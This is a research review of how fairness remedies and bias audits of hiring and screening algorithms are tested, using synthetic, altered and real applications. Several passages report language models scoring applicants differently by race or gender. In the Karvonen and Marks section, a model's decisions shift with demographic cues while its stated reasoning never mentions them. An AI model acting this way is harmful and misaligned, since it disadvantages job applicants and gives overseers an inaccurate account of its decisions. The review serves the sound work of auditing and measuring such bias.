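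In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) simulated data and added increasing amounts of label bias or selection bias, where the people in the data don't represent their group. When they scored models on unbiased data, fairness and accuracy could improve together. They wrote that every fairness method they tried failed under selection bias, except one that also learned from unlabelled examples. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines their results and disagrees about reweighing, which gives some training examples more weight so that both groups have the same success rate. It finds that reweighing corrected selection bias but not label bias, as its theory predicts.

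Fairness and accuracy can still conflict when the labels are correct. If 500 applicants in A and 400 in B were truly qualified, any model that accepted equal numbers from each group would make at least 100 mistakes. Experiments like these find no conflict partly because the designer made qualified applicants equally common, or nearly so, in both groups.

### FairCVtest

The best-known hiring test of this kind is FairCVtest, which Peña, Serna and colleagues built from 24,000 synthetic profiles and described in *Bias in Multimodal AI* (2020). Each profile has 12 features, covering education, availability, experience, a recommendation letter and knowledge of eight languages. The researchers drew education levels from US census figures without regard to gender or ethnicity, and gave each profile a photograph of a real face from a research database.

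They calculated each applicant's fair score as

*T* = *β* + Σ *αᵢxᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is the applicant's value on feature *i*, *αᵢ* is a weight chosen after consulting a recruitment expert, and *β* is a little random noise. The gender-biased scores then subtract a penalty from women. For the ethnicity-biased scores, the researchers penalised one group and overrated another, as *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023), a later paper on the same data, explains.

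Peña and colleagues trained a very small neural network on 19,200 profiles and had it score the other 4,800. The table shows who reached the top 100.

| Training scores | Inputs besides merit | Men, women | Ethnic groups 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Gender and ethnicity | 51, 49 | 33, 34, 33 |
| Biased | Gender and ethnicity | 87, 13 | 90, 9, 1 |
| Biased | None | 50, 50 | 32, 34, 34 |
| Biased | Photograph | 77, 23 | 53, 31, 16 |
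| Biased | Photograph, group information removed | 50, 50 | 35, 30, 35 |

The model did not use gender when the training scores were fair, so access to gender did not by itself make it biased. With biased scores, the model recovered much of the planted bias from photographs alone, even though the software that processed the faces had been trained only to recognise individuals. SensitiveNets, the remedy in the last row, penalises that software during training for any gender or ethnic information a detector can still find in its output.

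This is good evidence that a model can pick up a protected trait from data not labelled with it, but weak evidence for the remedy. The photographs contain no information about merit, so erasing part of them removes nothing useful for judging it, and leaving them out altogether worked just as well. In a real CV, the words that hint at an applicant's gender often also describe their work.

Leaving out gender also worked only because the researchers had made every merit feature independent of it. Real CVs lack that independence, and Buyreu Real's model partly inferred donors' gender from their text. A later version of the dataset includes short biographies. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) uses them in both original and gender-neutral form, and still treats the fair scores as the truth.

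Peña and colleagues also don't report how many applicants in each top 100 had one of the 100 highest fair scores, although they could calculate this from their data. A top 100 with 50 men and 50 women can still contain the wrong people, as in the example where a model added applicants at random.

### Planting causes

In FairCVtest, gender affects the biased score directly. A causal generator lets the designer plant less direct routes. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one feature to another means that the first helps determine the second. The program then creates each feature in turn using

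*Xᵢ* = *fᵢ*(PA*ᵢ*, *Uᵢ*)

where PA*ᵢ* stands for the features with arrows pointing to *Xᵢ*, and *Uᵢ* for everything else that affects it, which the program draws at random.

In *Causal Synthetic Data Generation in Recruitment*, Iommi, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) drew one graph for job offers and another for candidates, after four interviews with human resources staff at three Italian companies. In the job-offer graph, the arrows run from skills to education and experience, because employers start with the skills they need and work out what education and experience would provide them. In the candidate graph, the arrows run from education and experience to skills. The researchers estimated the functions *fᵢ* from existing data.

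They also added a link between gender and preferred working hours, whose strength they could adjust. In the unadjusted data, 76% of men want full-time work, compared with 41% of women and non-binary people. About 87% of the jobs are full-time, so a randomly chosen job matches a man's preference 69% of the time and a woman's or non-binary person's preference 43% of the time.

The researchers scored each candidate by how well they matched a job, with a weight of 0.8 for education, 0.5 for experience, 1.0 for skills and between 0 and 1 for hours. When hours have a weight of 0.5, men score about 0.13 higher than women on average, although gender has no effect on education, experience or skills. In ten runs, each with 300 jobs and 1,000 candidates, the gap disappeared when hours had no weight or when men and women had the same preferences.

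Hiding gender from a screener would not close this gap, because preferred hours would still affect the score. The same remedy works in FairCVtest, and an auditor who knows the graph can explain the difference.

The graph also allows a test that real data don't. The auditor can take a male applicant, change his gender to female, and regenerate only the features that gender affects, keeping the same random draws for everything else. Any change in the screener's score is then the effect of gender on that applicant.

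A graph can't determine whether a given route is unfair. Iommi and colleagues attribute the difference in hours to social norms about caring for a family, but an employer who needs a full-time worker may regard hours as a legitimate requirement. Their "ground-truth" score includes credit for matching hours, so a screener that reproduced it perfectly would also reproduce the gap.

They also didn't train a screener in their experiment. It shows how a link they deliberately built in changes a ranking they also built in, so the result follows largely from the design. The published account of one fairness measure is inconsistent, since an advantage for men lowers the measure in one experiment and raises it in another.

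### When the remedy matches the planted bias

In both projects the designer chose the form of the bias, so a remedy may succeed simply because it reverses that choice. *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) quotes a warning about "making up the data to suit the algorithm". A developer who believes that discrimination works like a fixed penalty will probably design a remedy for fixed penalties and build such a penalty into the test data.

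One way to measure this risk is to try the same remedies on several planted biases. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, did this with real records of students whose pass rates hardly differed between men and women. They treated the original results as fair and planted label bias by changing each student's score *S* to

*S* − *β* × *A* × scale + noise

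where *A* is 1 for the penalised group and 0 for the other, *β* sets the strength of the bias, and the scale is half the range of scores. If grades run from 0 to 20 and *β* is 0.3, a penalised student loses three points on average, enough to turn a 12 into a fail where the pass mark is 10.

They also planted several kinds of selection bias. The harshest, which they call malicious selection, deletes passing students from one group and failing students from the other. They trained models on the biased data, applied eight remedies and tested the results on the original data.

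| Remedy | After label bias | After malicious selection |
|---|---|---|
| Change borderline training labels until both groups pass equally often ("massaging") | Large loss of accuracy | New bias against the favoured group |
| Hide the student's group | Large loss of accuracy | Fairness and accuracy improve |
| Change uncertain predictions to equalise pass rates | One of the two best remedies | New bias against the favoured group |
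| Change uncertain predictions to equalise true positive rates | One of the two best remedies | Fairness and accuracy improve |

A developer who planted only label bias would recommend the third remedy and reject hiding the group, while one who planted only malicious selection would do the opposite. Only the last of the four remedies did well in both tests. These results come from one course and one type of model, a random forest, but Legast and colleagues report that their conclusions about evaluating remedies hold for their other datasets.

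Hiding the group after label bias worked perfectly in FairCVtest but poorly here, probably because FairCVtest selected a top 100 and this test used a fixed pass mark. A model that can't see an applicant's group spreads the penalty over everyone. All the scores fall together, which barely affects who makes the top 100 but pushes many people below a fixed pass mark. In the course shown here, the penalised group was also 82% of the students, so most of the training labels carried the penalty. An employer with a fixed cutoff score should therefore not rely on a test that only compared rankings.

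Label bias generally harmed the models more than selection bias did. With plenty of data and informative features, models trained on skewed samples stayed close to the fair baseline unless the skew was extreme. But selection bias distorted every measure the researchers used for evaluation, including selection rates, which label bias does not affect.

### Bias supplied by people

A designer can collect biased judgements about people whose true results are known, instead of inventing the bias. Lenders and her supervisor, Toon Calders, published such a dataset in 2023. It covers 856 secondary-school students rather than job applicants, and the correct label is whether the student passed an exam. To get biased labels, Lenders and Calders showed participants eight facts about each student, such as study time and alcohol consumption, and asked them to rank eight students at a time by expected performance.

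In the version used for testing, the two students ranked lowest in each group of eight are labeled as failing and the two ranked highest as passing, whatever their real results. The middle four keep their correct labels. The biased labels mark 30% of the boys who passed (105 of 346) as failing, compared with 15% of the girls who passed (54 of 361). They also mark 25% of the girls who failed as passing, compared with 9% of the boys who failed.

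This bias doesn't look like a fixed penalty on boys. Many of the students wrongly marked as failing reported little study or heavy drinking. Boys did worse overall partly because more of them drank heavily or studied little. Among the heavy drinkers, the labels wrongly failed a slightly larger share of girls (37%) than of boys (34%). A remedy designed to reverse a penalty on boys would therefore help some boys who hadn't been harmed by the labels and miss girls who had been.

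The researchers still planted part of the bias, because two of the three versions of the task began with information suggesting that boys do worse at school. The participants were also online volunteers who never saw the students' work, so they had to guess more than a recruiter reading a full application would.

Lenders trained models on the biased labels and tested them on the real results. Massaging and another remedy, which repeatedly adjusts the penalties for different errors, brought the pass rates of boys and girls closer together. Both remedies looked effective when tested on the biased labels, but on the real results they made the models less accurate than using no remedy, because some of the students they moved up didn't deserve to pass.

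*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) tested ten methods on the same students. Fairer models were less accurate on the biased labels, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate on the real results. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the real results.

In both studies, biased labels were a poor guide for choosing a method. Their results differ on whether equalising pass rates makes predictions more accurate, perhaps because they mostly tested different methods. The dataset is also too small to rank methods reliably, since accuracy measured on a fifth of the students has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Defrance and colleagues note that datasets with both kinds of label are rare and often small.

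### Bias supplied by employers

In hiring data from correspondence studies, the bias comes from real employers, and the researcher knows that the groups of applicants are equally qualified on average. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the age experiment by Neumark, Burn and Button (2019), who sent 40,208 fictitious applications to 13,371 openings in 11 US cities. The jobs were in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security, and the applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. Compared with the youngest group, callback rates were 18% lower for the middle group and 35% lower for the oldest.

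Sariola and colleagues combined the two older groups. In the data they used, employers called back 2,505 of 13,401 young applicants (18.7%) and 3,587 of 25,532 older ones (14.0%). The researchers trained random forests and neural networks to predict callbacks, as a firm might do to automate its past decisions. To test whether rebalancing the training data, a common remedy, removes the discrimination, they randomly deleted older applicants who had received no callback until both groups had the same callback rate.

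Testing the remedy properly requires labels free of age bias. The design of the experiment implies that the two callback rates should be equal, but not which employers would have decided differently if the applicant had been another age. The researchers estimated this with a method called virtual twins. A random forest predicts each applicant's chance of a callback, first as a young person and then as an older one with the same résumé. The estimated effect of being young is

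*τ*(*x*) = *Ŷ*(*x*, young) − *Ŷ*(*x*, older)

If the forest estimates that someone has a 24% chance of a callback as a young applicant and 15% as an older one, *τ* is 9 percentage points. The repair takes a callback from the young applicant with the largest *τ* and gives one to an older applicant, then repeats until the two groups' callback rates match. Based on the published totals, this takes about 408 swaps and leaves both rates at 15.6%.

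In every test, the model selected the top 16% of applicants. The researchers subtracted the false positive rate for older applicants from the rate for young ones, so a positive figure means the model favours the young. These are the results for random forests, in percentage points. For the last column, the researchers deleted older applicants with callbacks until the callback gap was 10 points, about twice the original.

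| Training labels | Test labels | Original data | Discrimination doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalanced | As recorded | −3.1 | −3.8 |
| Rebalanced | Repaired | +4.2 | +13.3 |
| Repaired | Repaired | +1.7 | +4.9 |

With no remedy and the recorded labels, the figure was +3.8. Rebalancing seems to remove the bias, and even reverse it slightly, only when the researchers test the model on the recorded labels. On the repaired labels, rebalanced neural networks had a gap of 9.5 points. Training on repaired labels reduced the random forest's gap by 60% and lowered its AUC by about one point, or about two points when discrimination was doubled.

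The researchers also planted selection bias by deleting applicants until 90% of the young ones and 10% of the older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that employers reward. The gap for rebalanced neural networks was then −11 points on the recorded labels and +27 on the repaired ones. The researchers conclude that equal callback rates in the training data don't ensure fairness, and that a standard test can even show bias in the wrong direction.

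The general point is sound, since the example with two groups of 1,000 shows that equal selection rates can hide bad choices. The size of the effect is much less certain. If the same model is tested on both sets of labels, 408 swaps can move the gap by at most about 5.5 points, even if the model selected every applicant whose label changed. The published shift is 7.3 points. Doubling the discrimination raises the limit to about 11 points, but the published shift is 17. Something besides the swaps must have contributed, such as differences between training runs or a repair that changed more labels than necessary.

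The published description of the repair also contains a likely mistake. Among older applicants without a callback, the repair as described picks the one with the smallest *τ*, which is the person whose age did the least harm. By the researchers' reasoning, it should pick the one with the largest. This may be a misprint. Their code is public, so someone could check it and rerun the experiment.

Even a correct repair would be an uncertain standard, because the experiment establishes that older and young applicants should have equal callback rates, but not what that rate should be. Without age discrimination, employers might have called older applicants as often as they now call young ones, with no young applicant losing a callback. The models also predicted callbacks little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.576 for the random forest and 0.59 for the neural network, so the estimates of *τ*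 for individuals are probably rough.

The model trained on repaired labels has a further advantage, because the researchers repaired its test labels with the same method. Its low gap shows that it learned to reproduce the repaired labels, but not that those labels identify the right people. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the applicants' true quality, that the repair may introduce new biases, and that they tested only a few remedies on one dataset.

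The experiment made the résumés comparable across ages, so an unbiased screener should select young and older applicants at about the same rate. An auditor can check this without labels, and so without guessing which callbacks were unjust. More than 80% of the applicants got no callback, so the false positive rates on the recorded labels should be close to the selection rates. By this standard, the rebalanced random forest probably favoured older applicants slightly.

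## Changing names on invented and on real applications

The young and older applicants in the age experiment were equally qualified only on average. An auditor testing a language model can submit the same application twice, changing only the name.

### What a matched pair measures

Let *Yᵢ*(*g*) be the model's answer to application *i* when it carries a name from group *g*. The answer may be a score, or 1 for an interview and 0 for a rejection. The effect of the name on that application is

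*Yᵢ*(Black) − *Yᵢ*(white)

and the audit reports the average over all applications.

Bertrand and Mullainathan had to compare different résumés because an employer might notice the same one arriving under two names. With a language model that keeps no memory between requests, an auditor can test the same résumé under both names. The applicant's merit is the same in both versions, so it can't explain a difference between the results, and the auditor doesn't need to know who is qualified.

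Changing the name measures the effect of the name, including whatever it suggests about class, but not bias that works through the rest of the application. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) point out that a screener that deletes every name would pass this test but could still penalise a group. They removed names, pronouns and colleges from real applications, and software could still predict race and gender quite accurately.

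The average also depends on which applications the auditor uses. Suppose a screener adds a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations to one group's scores and accepts everyone who scores above a cutoff. If it accepts 50% of the other group, the gap in acceptance rates is 8 percentage points. If it accepts 10%, the gap is 4 points, and if it accepts 95%, the gap is under 2 points. An auditor who uses borderline résumés can therefore find a much larger gap than one who uses strong résumés, even if the screener is equally biased in both cases.

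### Fictitious résumés and altered real ones

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each résumé's work history, education and skills at random from real-world distributions, then gave it a random name. With so many résumés, the groups have almost the same average qualifications, even though the résumés aren't matched pairs. The effects below are relative to white men.

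| Group | Score out of 100 | Chance of scoring at least 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 points |

An average rise of 0.38 points can matter because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. The rise could mean that one applicant in 13 moved up five points, some of them from 75 to 80. About 35% of all résumés scored at least 80.

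Pooling men and women nearly hides the effect of race. Black applicants overall scored only 0.07 points below white applicants, because Black women scored 0.16 above white women while Black men scored 0.30 below white men.

An and colleagues later also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. In their summary for VoxDev, they report that all five models favoured women and most gave Black men lower scores. They also describe both patterns as consistent across all five, so it's unclear whether one model was an exception on race.

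Gaebler and colleagues obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and used the 801 that included both a résumé and recorded interview answers. They made eight versions of each, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, by changing the name, pronouns, title and college. Eight models from 2023 and 2024 then rated every version from 1 to 5.

The models generally rated women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above white ones. The differences were small, and Gaebler and colleagues plot them on a scale from −0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-3.5's ratings of the original applications have a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 points, which is imprecise because the published shares add up to 110%. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations would then be 0.08 points, equivalent to rating one applicant in 12 a point higher. A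 later version of the study covers 11 models, and the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes the differences in that version as often just a few percentage points.

The two audits had similar results for women but not for Black men, although both used GPT-3.5. Gaebler and colleagues' richer material could explain the difference, but the audits also used different jobs, names and rating scales. When Gaebler and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only the résumés, without the interview answers, it still favoured women and minorities. This is some evidence that fuller applications don't reverse the result, at least for this model. Wang and Wu (2024), in *JobFair*, also found that gender bias didn't change with résumé content in eight of ten models.

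### The same tests on two pools

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on 525 résumés written by a language model and 1,175 from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. They used four embedding models to rank résumés against job adverts, then changed each top résumé and checked whether it stayed on the shortlist. They call the share that dropped out "exclusion".

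| Change to the résumé | Exclusion, generated | Exclusion, Kaggle |
|---|---|---|
| Name of another gender | 31.8% | 25.5% |
| Name of another race | 31.7% | 25.4% |
| Spaces in place of line breaks | 28.0% | 15.4% |

Exclusion after a name change was about a quarter higher on the generated résumés than on the real ones. Exclusion after a spacing change was nearly twice as high, probably because the generated résumés were more neatly formatted to begin with.

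Seshadri and colleagues suggest that the generated résumés scored higher because they were mostly for technology jobs and overlapped more. Closely spaced similarity scores alone could produce such a gap. Suppose a new name lowers a résumé's similarity score by 0.003. If neighbouring résumés are 0.001 apart, it falls three places, so changing the top five one at a time would push out three of them. If neighbours are 0.003 apart, it falls one place, and only the fifth would drop out. The new name lowers the score equally in both pools, but the exclusion rate is 60% in the first and 20% in the second.

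The Kaggle résumés may not be real applications either. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection as a realistic stand-in, and reports that its uploader took the résumés from a commercial résumé-building site. The two sets of résumés being compared therefore differ in occupation, format and origin, and nobody knows how much of the difference in results comes from one set being invented.

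### Adding an employer to the prompt

An auditor can also make the task more realistic without changing the applicants. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models 111 information-technology résumés with names signalling race and gender. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, which was enough to bring the gaps close to zero in the simple version of the task. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

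The results for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, all now older models, depended on the combination. The last row used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude Sonnet 4.

| Prompt | Form of answer | Gap in interview rates by race |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes or no | Close to zero |
| With details of Meta | Yes or no | 6 to 9 points in favour of Black candidates |
| With details of Meta | Reasoning, then yes or no | None measurable |
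| With an instruction to accept only the top 10% | Reasoning, then yes or no | Black candidates favoured again |

Four open models, three of them from Google's Gemma family, also developed gaps. Mistral Small 24B changed the most, with its gap growing from 2 points to 11. Across the main results, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial gaps.

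Meta's careers page includes phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have prompted the models to favour minorities. Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases and found gaps of similar size. The models' written reasoning did not explain the gaps. In one test, changing the demographic signal changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

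The researchers also changed the open models' internal activity. They measured how this activity differed, on average, between texts about people of different races or genders. Then, while a model processed a résumé, they moved that part of its activity to the midpoint between the groups, which cut the gaps to under 2.5 points. Because they had found these differences in a separate set of invented scenarios, the result is good evidence that the gaps came from how the models represent race and gender rather than from how the names happened to be spelled.

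The added details may have widened the gap by changing how many candidates the models accepted, rather than by making the models more biased. The same preference produces a larger gap when more candidates are near the cutoff. With the bonus of 0.2 standard deviations, a fall in acceptance from 95% to 50% would widen the gap from under 2 points to 8. The last row uses a different model because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone when told to be selective, which left almost no room for a gap. Auditors should therefore publish acceptance rates next to gaps. The explanation matters little to an employer, though, because its applicants would face the larger gap either way.

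Context doesn't always matter this much. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, and GPT-3.5 showed much the same preferences. Karvonen and Marks left out detailed job descriptions, so their "realistic" prompts still differ noticeably from what an employer would use.

### Changes that favour nobody in particular

The average effect of changing names can be near zero even when many individual decisions change. Seshadri and colleagues replaced names with others from the same group, such as one white woman's name with another's, and about as many résumés were excluded as when the new name signalled a different race or gender. Most of their headline figure therefore probably reflects sensitivity to names in general. A difference between the two directions of a name change is better evidence of bias. Mistral's embedding model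 dropped 63% of the top five generated résumés when a man's name was changed to a woman's, but only 28% when a woman's was changed to a man's.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, looked for the same problem in summaries, which recruiters may read instead of the résumé. They built 1,073 résumés from anonymised career histories and the US Department of Labor's lists of typical tasks, then made versions of each that differed only in the name, which came from one of eight groups defined by race and gender. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries, each with three factual sentences and one assessing how well the applicant suited the job.

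Changing the names hardly affected the usual measures. The average length of a summary varied by less than one word between groups, and a standard measure of positive or negative tone varied by at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The facts also stayed largely the same. But the sentence assessing the applicant sometimes changed noticeably, mostly in a small number of extreme cases and more often with the three open models than with GPT-4o mini. When a language model made hiring decisions from the summaries, these changes made the decisions less stable but didn't consistently help or harm any group.

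Models can answer the same request differently, so Nghiem and colleagues ran each request twice. The summaries shared fewer words when the name changed than when the same request was repeated. This shows that changing the name affects the summary, but it doesn't show that race or gender is the reason, because swapping two names from the same group might have the same effect. Adding name changes within a group, as Seshadri and colleagues did, would separate the effect of race or gender from that of the name itself. All the résumés were built by rule, so the study provides no evidence about how often real applicants' summaries would change.

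Yes-or-no decisions can be just as unstable. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 matched pairs of fictitious profiles, each pair with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two versions different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Most of these differences offset each other, leaving a net gap of 3 percentage points in favour of Black names. Some of the 15% may be ordinary variation between runs, although the study used settings meant to prevent it.

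### Opposite results

Several audits have found that models favour men or white applicants. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) used embedding models to match résumés to jobs. HR Dive reports that, across 550 real résumés, these models favoured white names 85% of the time and women's names 11% of the time. They never favoured Black men's names over white men's.

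Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 Kaggle résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary for each version. Every model's average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for men than for women. Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, found no clear bias by gender or race in three GPT models, but considerable bias in some older Llama and Mistral models.

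| Audit and models | Applications | Answer | Women compared with men | Black compared with white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Fictitious | Score out of 100 | Higher | Women higher, men lower |
| Gaebler and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and seven others | Real, altered | Rating out of 5 | Higher | Generally higher |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Fictitious | Yes or no | Lower | Lower |
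| Gao and colleagues, later models | Fictitious | Yes or no | Higher or similar | Higher or similar |
| Iso and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Real, altered | Score out of 10 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Keita and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and four others | Kaggle, altered | Salary | Lower | Varies by model |
| Karvonen and Marks, with company details | Real, altered | Yes or no | Higher or similar | Higher or similar |
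| Wilson and Caliskan, embedding models | Real, altered | Rank | Rarely higher | Usually lower |

Five of these audits tested GPT-3.5, which favoured women in two, favoured men in two and showed no clear preference in one. Whether the applications were invented or real doesn't explain the disagreement, because the invented ones gave results in both directions. OpenAI released several versions under the name GPT-3.5, which may account for part of it.

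The result from Iso and colleagues conflicts with the other results less than it seems to. They used only ten job-résumé pairs per occupation and a form of regression that sets small effects to exactly zero. A preference as small as the one An and colleagues found, less than half a point out of 100, could easily go undetected.

### Which causes anyone has isolated

Gao and colleagues kept the profiles, job adverts and prompt fixed, so any difference beyond chance must come from the model.

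| Model | Gap by race (positive favours white names) | Gap by gender (positive favours men) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | −5.80 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 points | Favours women or not significant |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 points | −2.12 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 points | Not significant |
| GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026) | Not significant | Not significant |

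Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations, in which models after 2023 were trained to avoid the older bias and sometimes overcorrect. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also suspect the training that developers use to correct bias. Neither study tested this by comparing a model before and after such training. The evidence for a reversal is also thin. Gao and colleagues tested models dating up to April 2026, but GPT-3.5 is their only one from 2023, and two of the other audits found that it favoured women. The better-supported conclusion is that an employer can't assume one model's result applies to another.

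Karvonen and Marks isolated the effect of adding company details to the prompt, although they added several at once. Rewording alone seems to matter less. Gaebler and colleagues had a model translate their prompt into another language and back, which changed many of the words, but GPT-3.5's preferences changed only modestly across four such versions.

Results can also depend on whether the answer is a rating or a ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only names in an experiment on hiring, lending and medical triage, and found no significant effect in any of 36 planned comparisons (*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, 2026, as described in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, 2026). Switching between rating and ranking changed the results about as much as the demographic signals did.

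Which applicants a model favours may also depend on what the auditor asks. GPT-4o mini favoured women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' test but estimated $899 less for them in Keita and colleagues' study. The two studies used different résumés, which could also explain the difference. Rozado (2026) found that models chose men and women about equally for bad outcomes such as layoffs but favoured women in other scenarios.

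Occupation seems to affect the size of the gender gap more than its direction. An and colleagues found higher scores for women both in jobs with many women and in jobs with few. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found the same preference in five models given Japanese-language résumés, slightly stronger in finance than in healthcare. Wang and Wu, however, found that bias against men was strongest in healthcare. None of these studies fully isolates the effect of occupation, because a nurse and an accountant need different résumés.

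In the résumés Keita and colleagues used, the male versions had words such as "decisive" and the female versions had words such as "empathetic", so the salary gap combined the effects of wording and identity details. To separate these effects, they varied the wording and the identity details (name, title and pronouns) independently on 300 résumés. Male-coded wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of four models and two recruiter roles, while male identity details raised it in four. Where the identity details had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. An auditor who changed both together would have attributed the whole gap to gender, although it came largely from the wording.

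No study has isolated the effect of using invented applicants. Seshadri and colleagues came closest, and their results suggest that generated résumés can exaggerate how often a name change affects a shortlist. The direction of a bias may still carry over to real applications. Claude 3 Haiku strongly favoured women on Gao and colleagues' fictitious profiles, and it was among the models that Gaebler and colleagues found generally rated women higher on real applications.

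A proper test would start with real applications and have a language model write an invented counterpart to each, with the same job, qualifications and length. The auditor would change the names on both, give them to the same models with the same prompt, and compare the gap between names on the real applications with the gap on the invented ones. If the model gives different answers to the two versions in 6% of pairs, as GPT-3.5 did in Gao and colleagues' test, the auditor would need about 9,000 real pairs and 9,000 invented ones for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between the gaps. With one pair from each of Gaebler and colleagues' 801 applications, the difference would have to be more than 3 points for the same chance of detection. Using several pairs of names on each application would help, but less than collecting more applications.

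## Do judgements of invented applicants predict judgements of real ones?

Most direct tests of whether judgements of invented people carry over to real ones have used human judges rather than software. Psychologists were already running such tests in the 1970s.

### The "paper people" dispute

Personnel psychologists often have raters score a worker or candidate from a short written description. They call these subjects "paper people". The method is cheap and lets the researcher change one fact at a time, and auditors like invented résumés for the same reasons.

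Gorman, Clover and Doherty (1978), in *Can We Learn Anything About Interviewing Real People*, compared judgements of the same people on paper and in person. In one study, graduate students in industrial psychology made predictions about undergraduates, using either test results plus an interview or the test results alone. In the other, experienced interviewers rated the paper credentials of people they had previously interviewed. The researchers concluded that judgements made on paper can't teach us anything about interviewing real people, but they published enough data for readers to judge for themselves.

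The paper people in both studies were files on real people, so the studies measure the effect of removing the interview and provide little evidence about the effect of inventing applicants. The missing interview is a weak objection to testing a résumé screener on written applicants, because a screener never meets anyone, but it is a stronger objection to using a shortlist to predict who will get the job.

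*Evaluating the performance of paper people* (Murphy, Herr and colleagues, 1986) compared 111 studies published between 1975 and 1984, in which raters either read descriptions of people or watched them, directly or on video. Effects were significantly larger with the written descriptions, or "paper people", though the size of the difference varied by area of research. Murphy and colleagues discuss this as a difference in signal-to-noise ratio, since a short description contains little besides the facts the researcher put there, while real behaviour contains much more.

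Some of that difference could come from how researchers measure effects. These studies usually divide the gap between two average ratings by the standard deviation of the ratings. Suppose good performers average one point more than poor ones, both on paper and on video. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.25 on paper and 2 on video, the effect is 0.8 on paper and 0.5 on video, although raters reward good performance equally in both. An auditor who reports the effect of an applicant's name in standard deviations should therefore also give it in rating points.

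Raters may also overlook a planted fact when they have more to read, which would shrink its effect in points. Language models may have done this with Castleman and colleagues' Reddit résumés.

A later meta-analysis, *Evaluating gender biases on actual job performance of real people* (2000), looked only at appraisals of real employees. In field studies that controlled for differences such as experience and rank, it found little overall gender bias. But ratings favoured men when all the raters were men, and stereotypically masculine measures of performance favoured men while feminine ones favoured women. A laboratory study with male raters or masculine measures could therefore find a real bias that is absent from the average workplace. It isn't clear how far this applies to hiring, because managers have watched their employees work, while recruiters know almost nothing about applicants.

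Laboratory methods also had defenders. Dobbins, Lane and Steiner (1988) used the subtitle of their *Note on the Role of Laboratory Methodologies in Applied Behavioural Research* to warn against discarding the good with the bad. The strength of this defence depends on the question. If a screener reacts to a name in a well-controlled test on invented applicants, that is enough to show that it can. Likewise, a screener that misses the lack of a nursing licence on a tidy one-page résumé has failed at something easier than its real job. Auditors need real applicants to learn how often such failures happen in practice or how serious their consequences are. Real applicants also matter when the controlled test finds nothing, because the screener may still fail on messier material.

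### Invented immigrants and real votes

The best direct test comes from outside hiring. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, including age, sex, education, origin, language skills and integration. They then accepted or rejected each applicant by secret ballot. Because researchers know what the leaflets contained, they can estimate how much each attribute affected the real votes.

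Origin had the largest effect on rejection. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education lowered the chance of rejection by about 3 percentage points, and most other attributes had little effect.

Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, recreated these decisions in a 2014 survey. They drew 1,979 Swiss citizens at random from the municipalities that had held the referendums and gave each ten tasks involving invented immigrants. The main analysis used people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums.

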